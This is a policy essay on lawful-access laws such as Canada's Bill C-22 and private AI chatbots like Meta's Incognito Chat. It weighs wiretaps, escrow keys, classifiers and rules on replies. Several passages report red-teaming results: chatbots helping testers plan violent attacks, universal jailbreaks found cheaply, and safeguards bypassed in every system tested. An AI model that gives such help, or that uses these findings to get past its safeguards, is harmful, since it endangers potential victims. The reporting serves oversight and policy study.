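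Both are persuasive reasons for a duty on telephone companies, but they have little bearing on chatbots, whose operators have mostly had no trouble finding and delivering conversations. Another argument in the notes is that Canada is the only Western democracy without a law of this kind. Officials admit, however, that other countries' laws are narrower, so the comparison supports having a capability law more than it supports this definition.

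Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22*, accept that Canada needs a lawful access law but title their discussion of the exemption "Backdoors by Another Name". Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026), in *(Un)forced Errors*, want Parliament to withdraw several parts of the bill. Israel told Global News that companies might have to "re-engineer their services to build surveillance tools into them". CP24 (2026) reported that Apple, Google and the Privacy Commissioner had all asked for significant changes in May. Woo quoted the commissioner's briefing materials, which cited the Salt Typhoon break-ins and warned that the new capabilities could expose Canadian companies to "precisely such attacks". The government replies that standardised systems would be more secure than the improvised arrangements companies use now. This may be true for telephone companies that already help police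 informally, but a private chatbot has no such arrangement to improve.

Police groups opposed further changes, including a requirement that the new duties be "necessary and proportionate", according to Geist (2026) in *No Compromise*. The Senate committee added the requirement anyway, by ten votes to two. Cabinet or the minister would have to be satisfied that each obligation meets this standard. The government opposes the change.

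On 3 December the Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to 6. Before that vote, Woo proposed that no company should have to decrypt information or "circumvent, remove, or reduce the effectiveness of" any electronic protection. Senators rejected the proposal by 49 votes to 13. Tony Dean, who opposed it, called it an attempt to weaken a law that police had sought for over two decades. He also said it was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. When Senator Paula Simons asked how both could be true, he answered, "I obviously believe it can." *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) takes its title from this exchange.

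CALEA exempts messaging services, as Geist points out, and almost certainly chatbots too, but another senator, Pierre Dalphond, asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google and Signal than the United States does. Woo's amendment would have mattered especially for private chatbots, because copying text from an enclave may not count as decrypting it, but it would be hard to deny that copying circumvents a protection. The bill has returned to the Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes before the bill can become law.

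### Making a private chatbot readable

Suppose a law like Bill C-22 is in force, Martin has used Incognito Chat, and his sister's call on Wednesday has led to a warrant. Meta and its auditors have published enough about the design to work out, in general terms, what changes Meta could make to comply. No government is known to have ordered any of these changes, and engineers who know the whole system might find better ones.

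| Method | Could police read Monday's chat? | Could they read later chats? | Who else is exposed? | Would a systemic-vulnerability exemption excuse Meta? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the private mode and keep logs | Only if Meta had already withdrawn it | Yes | Everyone who would have used the private mode | Probably not |
| Copy a named user's chats out of the enclave | No | Yes | Potentially every user | Arguable |
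| Keep a spare key | Yes, if the enclave had saved an encrypted copy | Yes | Every user, including their past chats | Probably |
| Let a classifier report chats | Yes, if it flagged the chat | Yes, if it flagged them | Anyone it wrongly flags | Probably not |
| Search the user's phone | Rarely | Only by hacking it or seizing it during a chat | People whose data is on the phone | Meta would not need one |

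### Withdrawing the private mode

Meta could stop offering Incognito Chat in the country and leave people with its ordinary chatbot, whose conversations it can read. Apple appears to have responded to its British notice in much the same way. The ordinary chatbot has no enclave for a phone to verify, and Meta would know who wrote what. The police could read Martin's log, but Meta would also hold other people's private questions, perhaps about an illness or a failing marriage. Hackers and opponents in lawsuits could try to obtain these too.

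The Canadian government probably could not order this directly, because the bill's retention power excludes content. But it could demand the ability to intercept one user's future conversations, and Meta might decide that the easiest way to comply was to withdraw the product.

The exemption would probably not help Meta, because the Canadian definition concerns a weakness "in the electronic protections" of a service, and without the enclave the chatbot would still be about as secure as most others. Meta could correctly argue that removing a protection exposes people more than a flaw in it would. Australia's wording is better for Meta because it covers making a systemic method of encryption less effective, which an order to abandon the enclave would do.

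### Copying one user's chats

The closest equivalent to a telephone tap would be a new version of the enclave's software that recognises Martin and sends a copy of his conversation to the police. The current software cannot recognise him because the anonymous token and the relay hide who he is. Every phone would therefore have to attach its user's identity to each request. Meta could encrypt that identity so that only the enclave could compare it with a list of targets, but users would no longer be anonymous to the enclave.

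Attestation makes it difficult to do this secretly, because the new version would have to appear in Cloudflare's log. One more entry might go unnoticed among the weekly updates, but researchers examining the programs could notice a function that compares users with a list and sends conversations elsewhere. Under a secret order, Meta would have to disguise the function, stop giving researchers the programs or ask the minister for permission to disclose the change. If it hid the list in a settings file that the fingerprint did not cover, it would recreate one of the flaws that Trail of Bits found before launch.

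Martin's phone would still receive a valid attestation that he had reached software Meta had approved, but that software would now include a wiretap.

The same software would run on every enclave, so a dishonest employee, a hacker or another government could read anyone's conversations by adding that person's name to the list. The intruders in Athens used Vodafone's interception software this way. The British "ghost" proposal for group chats has the same weakness.

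Whether the Canadian exemption applies would be a close question. The government would argue that only people named in warrants are at risk, while Meta would argue that all its users are at risk from anyone who can change the list. Meta has the better technical argument, and it would be easier to make under the Senate's definition, which no longer refers to international standards. But the exclusion for warrant targets gives the government a reasonable chance of winning. Even if it won, the police would get only what Martin wrote after the software had started looking for him, and could not recover Monday's conversation.

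### Keeping a spare key

To recover past conversations, Meta could make the enclave save an encrypted copy of each one and keep a key for use with a warrant. It might split the key between two institutions so that neither could use it alone. Attestation could remain accurate, because the phone would verify software that openly saves copies. But each copy would need a label traceable to its author, or nobody could find Martin's conversation among millions of others.

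A spare decryption key would let the police read everything Martin had written before anyone suspected him, which a wiretap cannot do. A thief who obtained the key could read it all too. *Keys Under Doormats* made this objection to stored keys for messaging, and it applies unchanged to chatbots.

This is the strongest case for an exemption, since the danger extends to people who are not under warrants. Meta could also rely on the Canadian decryption clause, under which a company without a key need not ensure that police can decrypt what its customers have encrypted. The bar on retaining content should protect the rest of the conversation. British law has no comparable exemption, so Meta would have to argue there that the notice was disproportionate or not reasonably practicable.

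### Letting a classifier report conversations

Incognito Chat already has classifiers inside the enclave, which can block an answer but cannot send a report outside it. Meta could allow them to send out a conversation that looks like a plan to kill somebody. This would be the chatbot equivalent of client-side scanning. It could have alerted a reviewer to Martin on Monday evening, before his sister rang the police.

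Attestation would still identify the software, but because Meta withholds its models and system prompts, even researchers could not tell whether a classifier now screened for political protest as well as murder. A report would also be of little use without a name, so each phone would have to send its user's identity in a sealed form that the enclave opened only when the classifier flagged something. People it never flagged could remain anonymous, at least in principle, but most of the people it identified would be innocent.

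A systemic-vulnerability exemption would probably not excuse Meta. If the law entitled a reviewer or police officer to see flagged conversations, the system would not be giving them to anyone unauthorised. Meta could object that hackers might exploit the new outward channel, but the enclave already sends out web searches. Its better argument in Canada would be that Bill C-22 does not authorise a search of everybody's conversations. The bill helps investigators use existing powers, and it does not allow regulations that create a new authority to access personal information. Such a search would need a separate law, for example one that provides for detection orders.

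### Searching the phone

The police could also seize Martin's phone instead of having Meta change its service. Attestation and anonymity would then continue to work for everyone else. Part 1 of Bill C-22 clarifies how a judge can authorise the police to examine data on a seized device. Such a search also exposes the messages and photos of Martin's friends and relatives, but it affects far fewer people than a change to the chatbot would.

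The conversation probably no longer exists, because Incognito Chat erases it when the user locks the phone. To read it, police would have to seize the phone during the chat, or hack it beforehand and watch what the user types. Hacking could also leave a security flaw unfixed in other people's phones, as GCHQ officials warned.

A legislature could respond by requiring the app to save every conversation on the user's phone, where police with a warrant could find it. An order could also require Apple or Google to make the phone's operating system keep the record. The companies might then be unable to rely on the Canadian exemption. Diab points out in *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill* that the exemption protects an "electronic service", and that the minister could classify an operating system as equipment instead.

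Saving conversations on users' phones would avoid a central archive, and Meta still could not read them. For most users, this would be less dangerous than a spare key or a wiretap in the enclave. It would be worse for someone who fears a person at home more than she fears Meta. For example, a woman who asks how to leave a violent husband may have chosen the private mode because he looks through her phone.

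## Where does the comparison fail because the model writes the reply?

Each way of making Incognito Chat readable has a counterpart in telephone or messaging law, from the wiretap to client-side scanning. But Meta's own model writes the replies in Incognito Chat, whereas another person writes them in an ordinary WhatsApp conversation. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much this difference should matter.

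### A new debate or an old one?

Christakis and Swire set out the case for both views. The debate about private chatbots may be new because the company runs one end of the conversation with its own product, whereas a messaging company only routes what people write to each other. The state now wants Meta to stay able to read what customers tell its chatbot, rather than to expose what two customers told each other. Private chatbots also create a problem that encrypted messaging never had, because "the provider originates content it cannot inspect". If Ben sends Anna an encrypted threat, he can be held responsible for writing it, but if Incognito Chat helped Martin plan his attack, no person would have written the advice and the company would not know that its product had given it.

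The dispute over access to AI conversations may instead repeat the encryption debate of the 1990s. In both cases, a company chooses to make content unreadable to itself, and customers choose that service even though unencrypted alternatives are available. The state objects to the same corporate decision and intervenes in the same way. If so, proportionality decides the matter, as it does for messaging, and access is acceptable only if the help to investigators justifies the harm to everyone else's privacy and security.

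Proportionality is probably the right test for access to both private messages and AI conversations, but the result may differ when a company's model writes half the conversation. As part of the test, European courts ask whether a less intrusive measure could achieve the same aim. An encrypted messaging service has few such measures available, but a chatbot company can control what its model writes. A court would therefore have to consider whether that control is enough before allowing the state to demand access as well.

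### The company takes part in the conversation

Interception normally means an outsider listening to other people's conversation, so the person who answers a telephone call doesn't intercept it. Under US federal law, that person may generally record the call and let the police listen without a warrant. The telephone company has much less freedom, because the Wiretap Act forbids it to monitor calls at random except for quality checks. If a chatbot company is the recipient of its users' prompts, it is in the same position as the person who answered the call.

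In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a customer complained that Amazon had intercepted information he sent it. A federal court in California held that Amazon was the second party to the communication, and that receiving messages from customers did not make it a provider of communication services. Courts do treat an exchange with a website as an electronic communication, as Stanford CIS points out, but the website's owner can still be the recipient.

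The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with the consent of an "intended recipient". If OpenAI is the intended recipient of every prompt, it could consent on its own behalf and send the police any conversation it chose, even if it didn't believe anyone was in danger. Its insistence on warrants for user content would then be a company policy that it could change. No court seems to have accepted this argument for chatbots, and a court that compared them to email or online storage would probably reject it.

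So the company's part in the conversation supports access, but mainly voluntary access. It helps to explain why a company may talk to the police, but doesn't show that the company must be able to. People have no general duty to remember their conversations, and the law requires some people, such as doctors, to keep them confidential.

Supporters of mandatory access could find a better precedent in finance. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to record telephone calls about clients' orders and keep the recordings for at least five years so that regulators can check them. The state can therefore require a party to a conversation to keep a record of it. But those calls concern particular transactions, and the recording also protects the client in a dispute. A similar rule for chatbots would make providers record people's questions about their illnesses and marriages, and most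 of those records would never be used in an investigation.

### A chatbot can refuse

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* warns that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. This is true of the provider's staff, but its model can decline to help, even inside an enclave. Messaging services such as WhatsApp can't do anything equivalent, because they can't make one user give another a more responsible answer.

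A refusal also does much less damage than a police report when the software is wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer safety classifiers refused 0.05% of requests on real traffic, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a hypothetical service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If each refusal were a report instead, the police would be overwhelmed. With refusals, some people lose an answer, perhaps including the novelist with her thriller, but the police don't visit her. Companies can therefore use classifiers to block answers at error rates that would be intolerable for reporting users.

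Some chatbots refuse far more reliably than others. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses, while Meta AI helped in 97%.

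Some of this help would have been harmless in another context. ChatGPT provided maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence. Martin's question about shift times is similar, since nearly everyone who asks it has an ordinary reason. Incognito Chat, Meta's private chatbot, launched months after the CCDH test with a model called Muse Spark, so the result for Meta AI may no longer apply. But if Incognito Chat were similarly helpful to attackers, no reviewer would see it happen.

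Professional testers have found weaknesses in the better chatbots too. In December 2025 the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described huge progress on safeguards, but testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined. In 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco tested models with questions about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none was fully resistant and that attacks on the weakest succeeded 88% of the time.

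GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, has covertly tested common AI platforms. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that they could produce viable attack plans. The four platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, 2026). Investigators needed less than 12 hours with each (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). Two helped with a bomb and the other two with an attack on the electricity grid.

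Other tests show that much stronger protection is possible. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking its newer classifiers, and none of them got full answers to all eight forbidden questions. This protection also takes less computing power than it used to. The previous version increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new one needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline classifier.

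*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, compared four companies' models under identical conditions. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that gets a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its approach would cost more than $14,000, though an expert might do it for less.

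These results are compatible with GAO's because FAR.AI and Anthropic looked for methods that work repeatedly, mainly in the most dangerous fields, whereas GAO's investigators needed only one feasible plan from each chatbot, as would an ordinary attacker. Safeguards can also fail for administrative reasons, without anyone defeating them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters did not cover these chats for eleven months. Attestation might make such a gap easier to notice in an operator-blind chatbot, if the classifier were part of the software whose fingerprint outsiders check.

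A model's ability to refuse counts most against mandatory access when an attacker needs expertise. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon and cannot get competent help may never become dangerous, even if nobody reads his questions. Martin already knows the warehouse and the people who work there, so a refusal may deny him one piece of advice, but he can still attack them. For that kind of violence, refusals are a weak substitute for a warning to the police. Testers have also found failures in refusals, which gives supporters of monitoring a fair argument for a second safeguard.

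### Almost every conversation is new

Scanning for known illegal content would find little in a chatbot conversation, because people put questions in their own words and the model composes a new answer each time. A company can compare uploaded files with a list of illegal ones, but Incognito Chat accepts only text. The European Parliament tried to limit message scanning to known material, and a scan limited in that way would find almost nothing there. A company required to search chatbot conversations would have to judge their meaning from the start, and such judgements produce false alarms.

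This is a strong reason against a general search but not against an access order. A detective with a warrant for Martin's log doesn't need a list of forbidden sentences, because she can read the whole conversation and compare it with what his sister told her.

Supporters of searching can reply that a scanner on WhatsApp would examine messages that otherwise only people read, whereas a chatbot's model already processes every word. Classifiers already screen many conversations to determine whether to block a reply, so a duty to search would only add the step of reporting to someone. The model can also ask the user what the information is for, which a message scanner can't do. The novelist could explain her plot before any reviewer saw her questions.

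But disclosing a conversation to someone else can endanger a person's privacy, job or safety. Most people don't mind a spelling checker scanning their letters, but they would mind very much if it forwarded some of them to the police. Asking users to explain themselves would help less than it seems to, because Martin could claim to be a novelist too.

### What does a prompt prove?

Even software that understood every word might not know what the user intended. A woman who asks how a stalker could find her address may be afraid of one, or she may be trying to find someone else's address. A student or a journalist could ask the same question. The EFF compares what a single chat can reveal to the intimate details people once locked away in a handwritten diary, and people write in diaries about things they will never do.

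Expert questions are no easier to judge. The filters in Cisco's tests let dangerous requests through, but AI safeguards have also blocked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose job includes preventing outbreaks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The word "could" matters because vaccine and weapons research can require some of the same knowledge.

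Messages and prompts also differ in criminal law. An adult who sends a sexual message to a child may commit a crime by sending it. A man who sends abuse images to an acquaintance has distributed them, and two people who agree by message to rob a bank may be guilty of conspiracy. Each of these messages reaches another person, as a victim or an accomplice, whereas Martin is writing to a chatbot. In many legal systems, his questions on their own would be only evidence about a crime he hasn't begun, and police might need to find a further step before they could charge him with attempting it.

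Some exchanges with a model can still be crimes in themselves. British law makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, so a user who asks for a bomb-making manual and receives it could be committing a crime. A user who gets a model to produce child abuse images may also commit an offence immediately. The difference becomes smaller still when chatbots act as agents. If someone instructs an AI agent to break into a company's network and it does so, the instruction has caused harm without a human accomplice.

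The lack of a human recipient both weakens and strengthens the case for access. Police have less reason to intrude if there is no victim yet, and a duty to report every alarming question would treat thoughts as if they were acts. But with no recipient to come forward, only the company could report Martin's plan, and only if it could read the conversation. A warrant is easier to defend here than a reporting duty, because investigators who already have other evidence can use that evidence to interpret an ambiguous question.

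### Leaving for a model with no provider

A capability duty can't reach Martin if he runs an open-weight model on his own laptop, so what the duty could achieve depends partly on how good such models are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Both open models are much too large for an ordinary laptop, so Martin would have to rent powerful computers or accept a weaker model. Skilled criminals could more easily afford to rent the computers.

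Governments have seen criminals leave mainstream messaging services too. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging at high prices, and police believed most customers were criminals. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators got into the network, which had about 60,000 users, and read messages. By 2023, Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran a similar service, ANOM, which criminals paid to use. Police announced over 800 arrests from that operation in June 2021.

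Those operations worked because criminals have to reach each other, so they gathered on one network that the police could break into or, with ANOM, supply. People who run a model at home can use it alone, with no central server for the police to infiltrate. They download the same files as students and small businesses, so their choice of software hardly makes them suspects. The police could offer a doctored chatbot program, as the FBI did with phones, but they would probably catch mostly hobbyists.

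Users can also leave a chatbot more easily than a messaging app such as WhatsApp, because they don't have to persuade their friends to move with them.

This weighs against a capability duty, since the people with most to hide can avoid it while everyone else remains subject to it. But critics can overstate the point, because a duty on the big companies would still catch some careless users even if it missed many careful ones. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first, although open-weight models were available. Many violent people are careless, impulsive or unaware that anyone is watching, and wiretaps still catch criminals who know that police can listen to telephones.

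Open-weight models also limit what rules about replies can achieve. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models if one refuses them, so everybody's safety partly depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but they can try to make it safer before release by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, but warned that further training might undo it.

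### Rules for what the chatbot writes

When there is a company to regulate, a legislature can make rules about the chatbot's replies without requiring access to anyone's conversations. American states have begun to do this, mostly to protect children. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which most of them define as chatbots that behave somewhat like people and can keep up a relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several extend this procedure to violence against others. Most of the laws require reasonable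 precautions against certain kinds of harm to children. Connecticut's stricter law forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions. Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027.

California has since gone further with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. It passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

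Most of the new duties apply from July 2027 to companies that let children use companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to reduce those it finds. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or hurt others, simulating romance, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety worry to an adult.

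Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Larger companies will also need independent audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by January 2029.

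No provision requires the company's staff to be able to read conversations, and an operator-blind chatbot could meet most of the duties.

| Duty under Adam's Law | Could an operator-blind chatbot comply? |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Yes, using invented conversations |
| Take reasonable measures against harmful replies | Yes, with training and classifiers inside the enclave |
| Refer a child in crisis to help | Yes, within the conversation |
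| Respond to a credible, imminent threat of self-harm by alerting a linked parent or connecting the child to a crisis line | Yes, by offering the crisis line; alerting a parent would need a message to leave the enclave |
| Preserve records of chats that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years, in certain cases | The company would have no record to preserve |
| Undergo independent audits | Yes, but auditors could not sample real conversations |

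The duty to preserve records is the closest the law comes to mandatory access. It begins when the company has alerted a parent about an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It covers "any record", which seems to mean only records that exist. A company with an operator-blind chatbot would rarely learn enough to trigger the duty, and would have no records to preserve even if it did.

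Such a chatbot might not even be covered by the law. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read this as requiring the chatbot to remember earlier interactions. Meta's Incognito Chat forgets everything when a session ends, so Meta could argue that it is not a companion chatbot, even though the same model with a memory would be. Legislators who want the rules to cover private chatbots should probably close this gap.

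Rules for children create their own privacy problem because the company has to know who is a child. Under Adam's Law, it must determine each user's age or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. For apps, the phone will usually supply only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so an enclave could receive the bracket without learning the user's name. On the web, companies may need stronger evidence. California's proposed regulations would permit facial analysis, identity documents, or cryptographic proof that someone is an adult.

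*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, advises against age checks for all users and restrictions on content. It instead recommends parental controls and a system that flags children's accounts. The flag would spare adults from proving their age, but would miss a child whose parents never set it. If companies must check ages, a cryptographic proof harms anonymity much less than a copy of a passport.

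### Who answers for a reply that nobody kept?

Courts can also hold companies responsible for replies by awarding damages against them. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law generally shields online services, including messaging companies, from liability for what other people write. A chatbot company has more trouble using that defence because its own model composed the reply. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that such text would not be protected, but the Court has not decided the question.

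Many of the current lawsuits depend on what the company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire include the Tumbler Ridge cases among these, along with suits by the families of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They point out that monitoring creates evidence for plaintiffs, whereas a company that can't read conversations gives up "the capacity to be later found to have known".

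Operator-blind chat would still leave the company open to some liability, because a plaintiff could argue that it should have foreseen the danger or had designed the product badly. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case allowed product liability claims over defects in Character.AI's app to go ahead. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Design claims suit private chatbots well because they concern the tests and filters the company chose before release. Christakis and Swire likewise conclude that accountability must move to the design phase.

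Such a claim may be hard to prove, however. Adam Raine's parents could sue over particular replies because they found his conversations after his death. If a chatbot deletes every conversation, a family might never learn of any harmful replies. Legislators could reduce this problem without giving the company access, for instance by requiring private chatbots to let users save a copy signed by the enclave, so that a court could tell whether it was genuine. But users would have to choose to save a copy, and a suicidal teenager might not.

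Testing is a more dependable way to check a private chatbot. GAO, CCDH and FAR.AI wrote their own prompts, so they did not need to read any real user's conversations. A regulator could test Incognito Chat in the same way, before release and again whenever Cloudflare's log showed that Meta had changed the software. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard, based on defences that companies already use, that governments could require when they buy AI. This would put pressure on the companies with the weakest safeguards, which have the most room to improve.

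### Checking the user instead of the conversation

A company can also control who gets to use a model's most dangerous abilities. A model that helps find security flaws is useful both to engineers who repair them and to criminals who exploit them, and a filter can't distinguish the two groups when they send the same request. If the company checks identities and professional credentials first, it can give a hospital's security team more help than an anonymous user. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models through its programming interface.

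Identity checks suit a narrow group of professional users much better than the public. A laboratory can reasonably be asked to prove its identity before using a powerful biological model, but someone asking about an abusive partner should not have to do the same. Vetted users could still have private conversations, since they could in principle receive an anonymous token that proves only that they passed the check.

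Access controls are far from foolproof. The users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were scientists, so a check of their qualifications might have let them in. Anthropic had to look at how they were using Claude to find a problem. That is a good reason to monitor the few people who have access to the most dangerous abilities, even if everyone else can chat privately. Restricting access to a tool also achieves less if other people can rebuild it, so AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

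### What rules about replies cannot do

Supporters of mandatory access can accept all of these measures and still object that none of them identifies an attacker. Martin's chatbot might have passed every test, refused to tell him how to get a weapon past the entrance and given him a crisis line number. His former colleagues would still not have known that he was coming on Friday. A determined attacker could also turn to another model or carry on without help.

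Good replies also cannot provide evidence afterwards. Suppose the police arrest Martin at the entrance with a knife, and he says he carries it for work. His questions from that Monday could help prove his intent. They could also help clear him if the log showed he had been asking about security for a job application. With an operator-blind chatbot, neither the prosecution nor the defence would have the log.

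How much this matters depends on what else investigators can find. Martin's sister can testify, his phone may contain messages or searches, and a shop assistant may remember selling him the knife. If he had told only the chatbot and bought nothing, the police might have had no warning, even with a capability duty.
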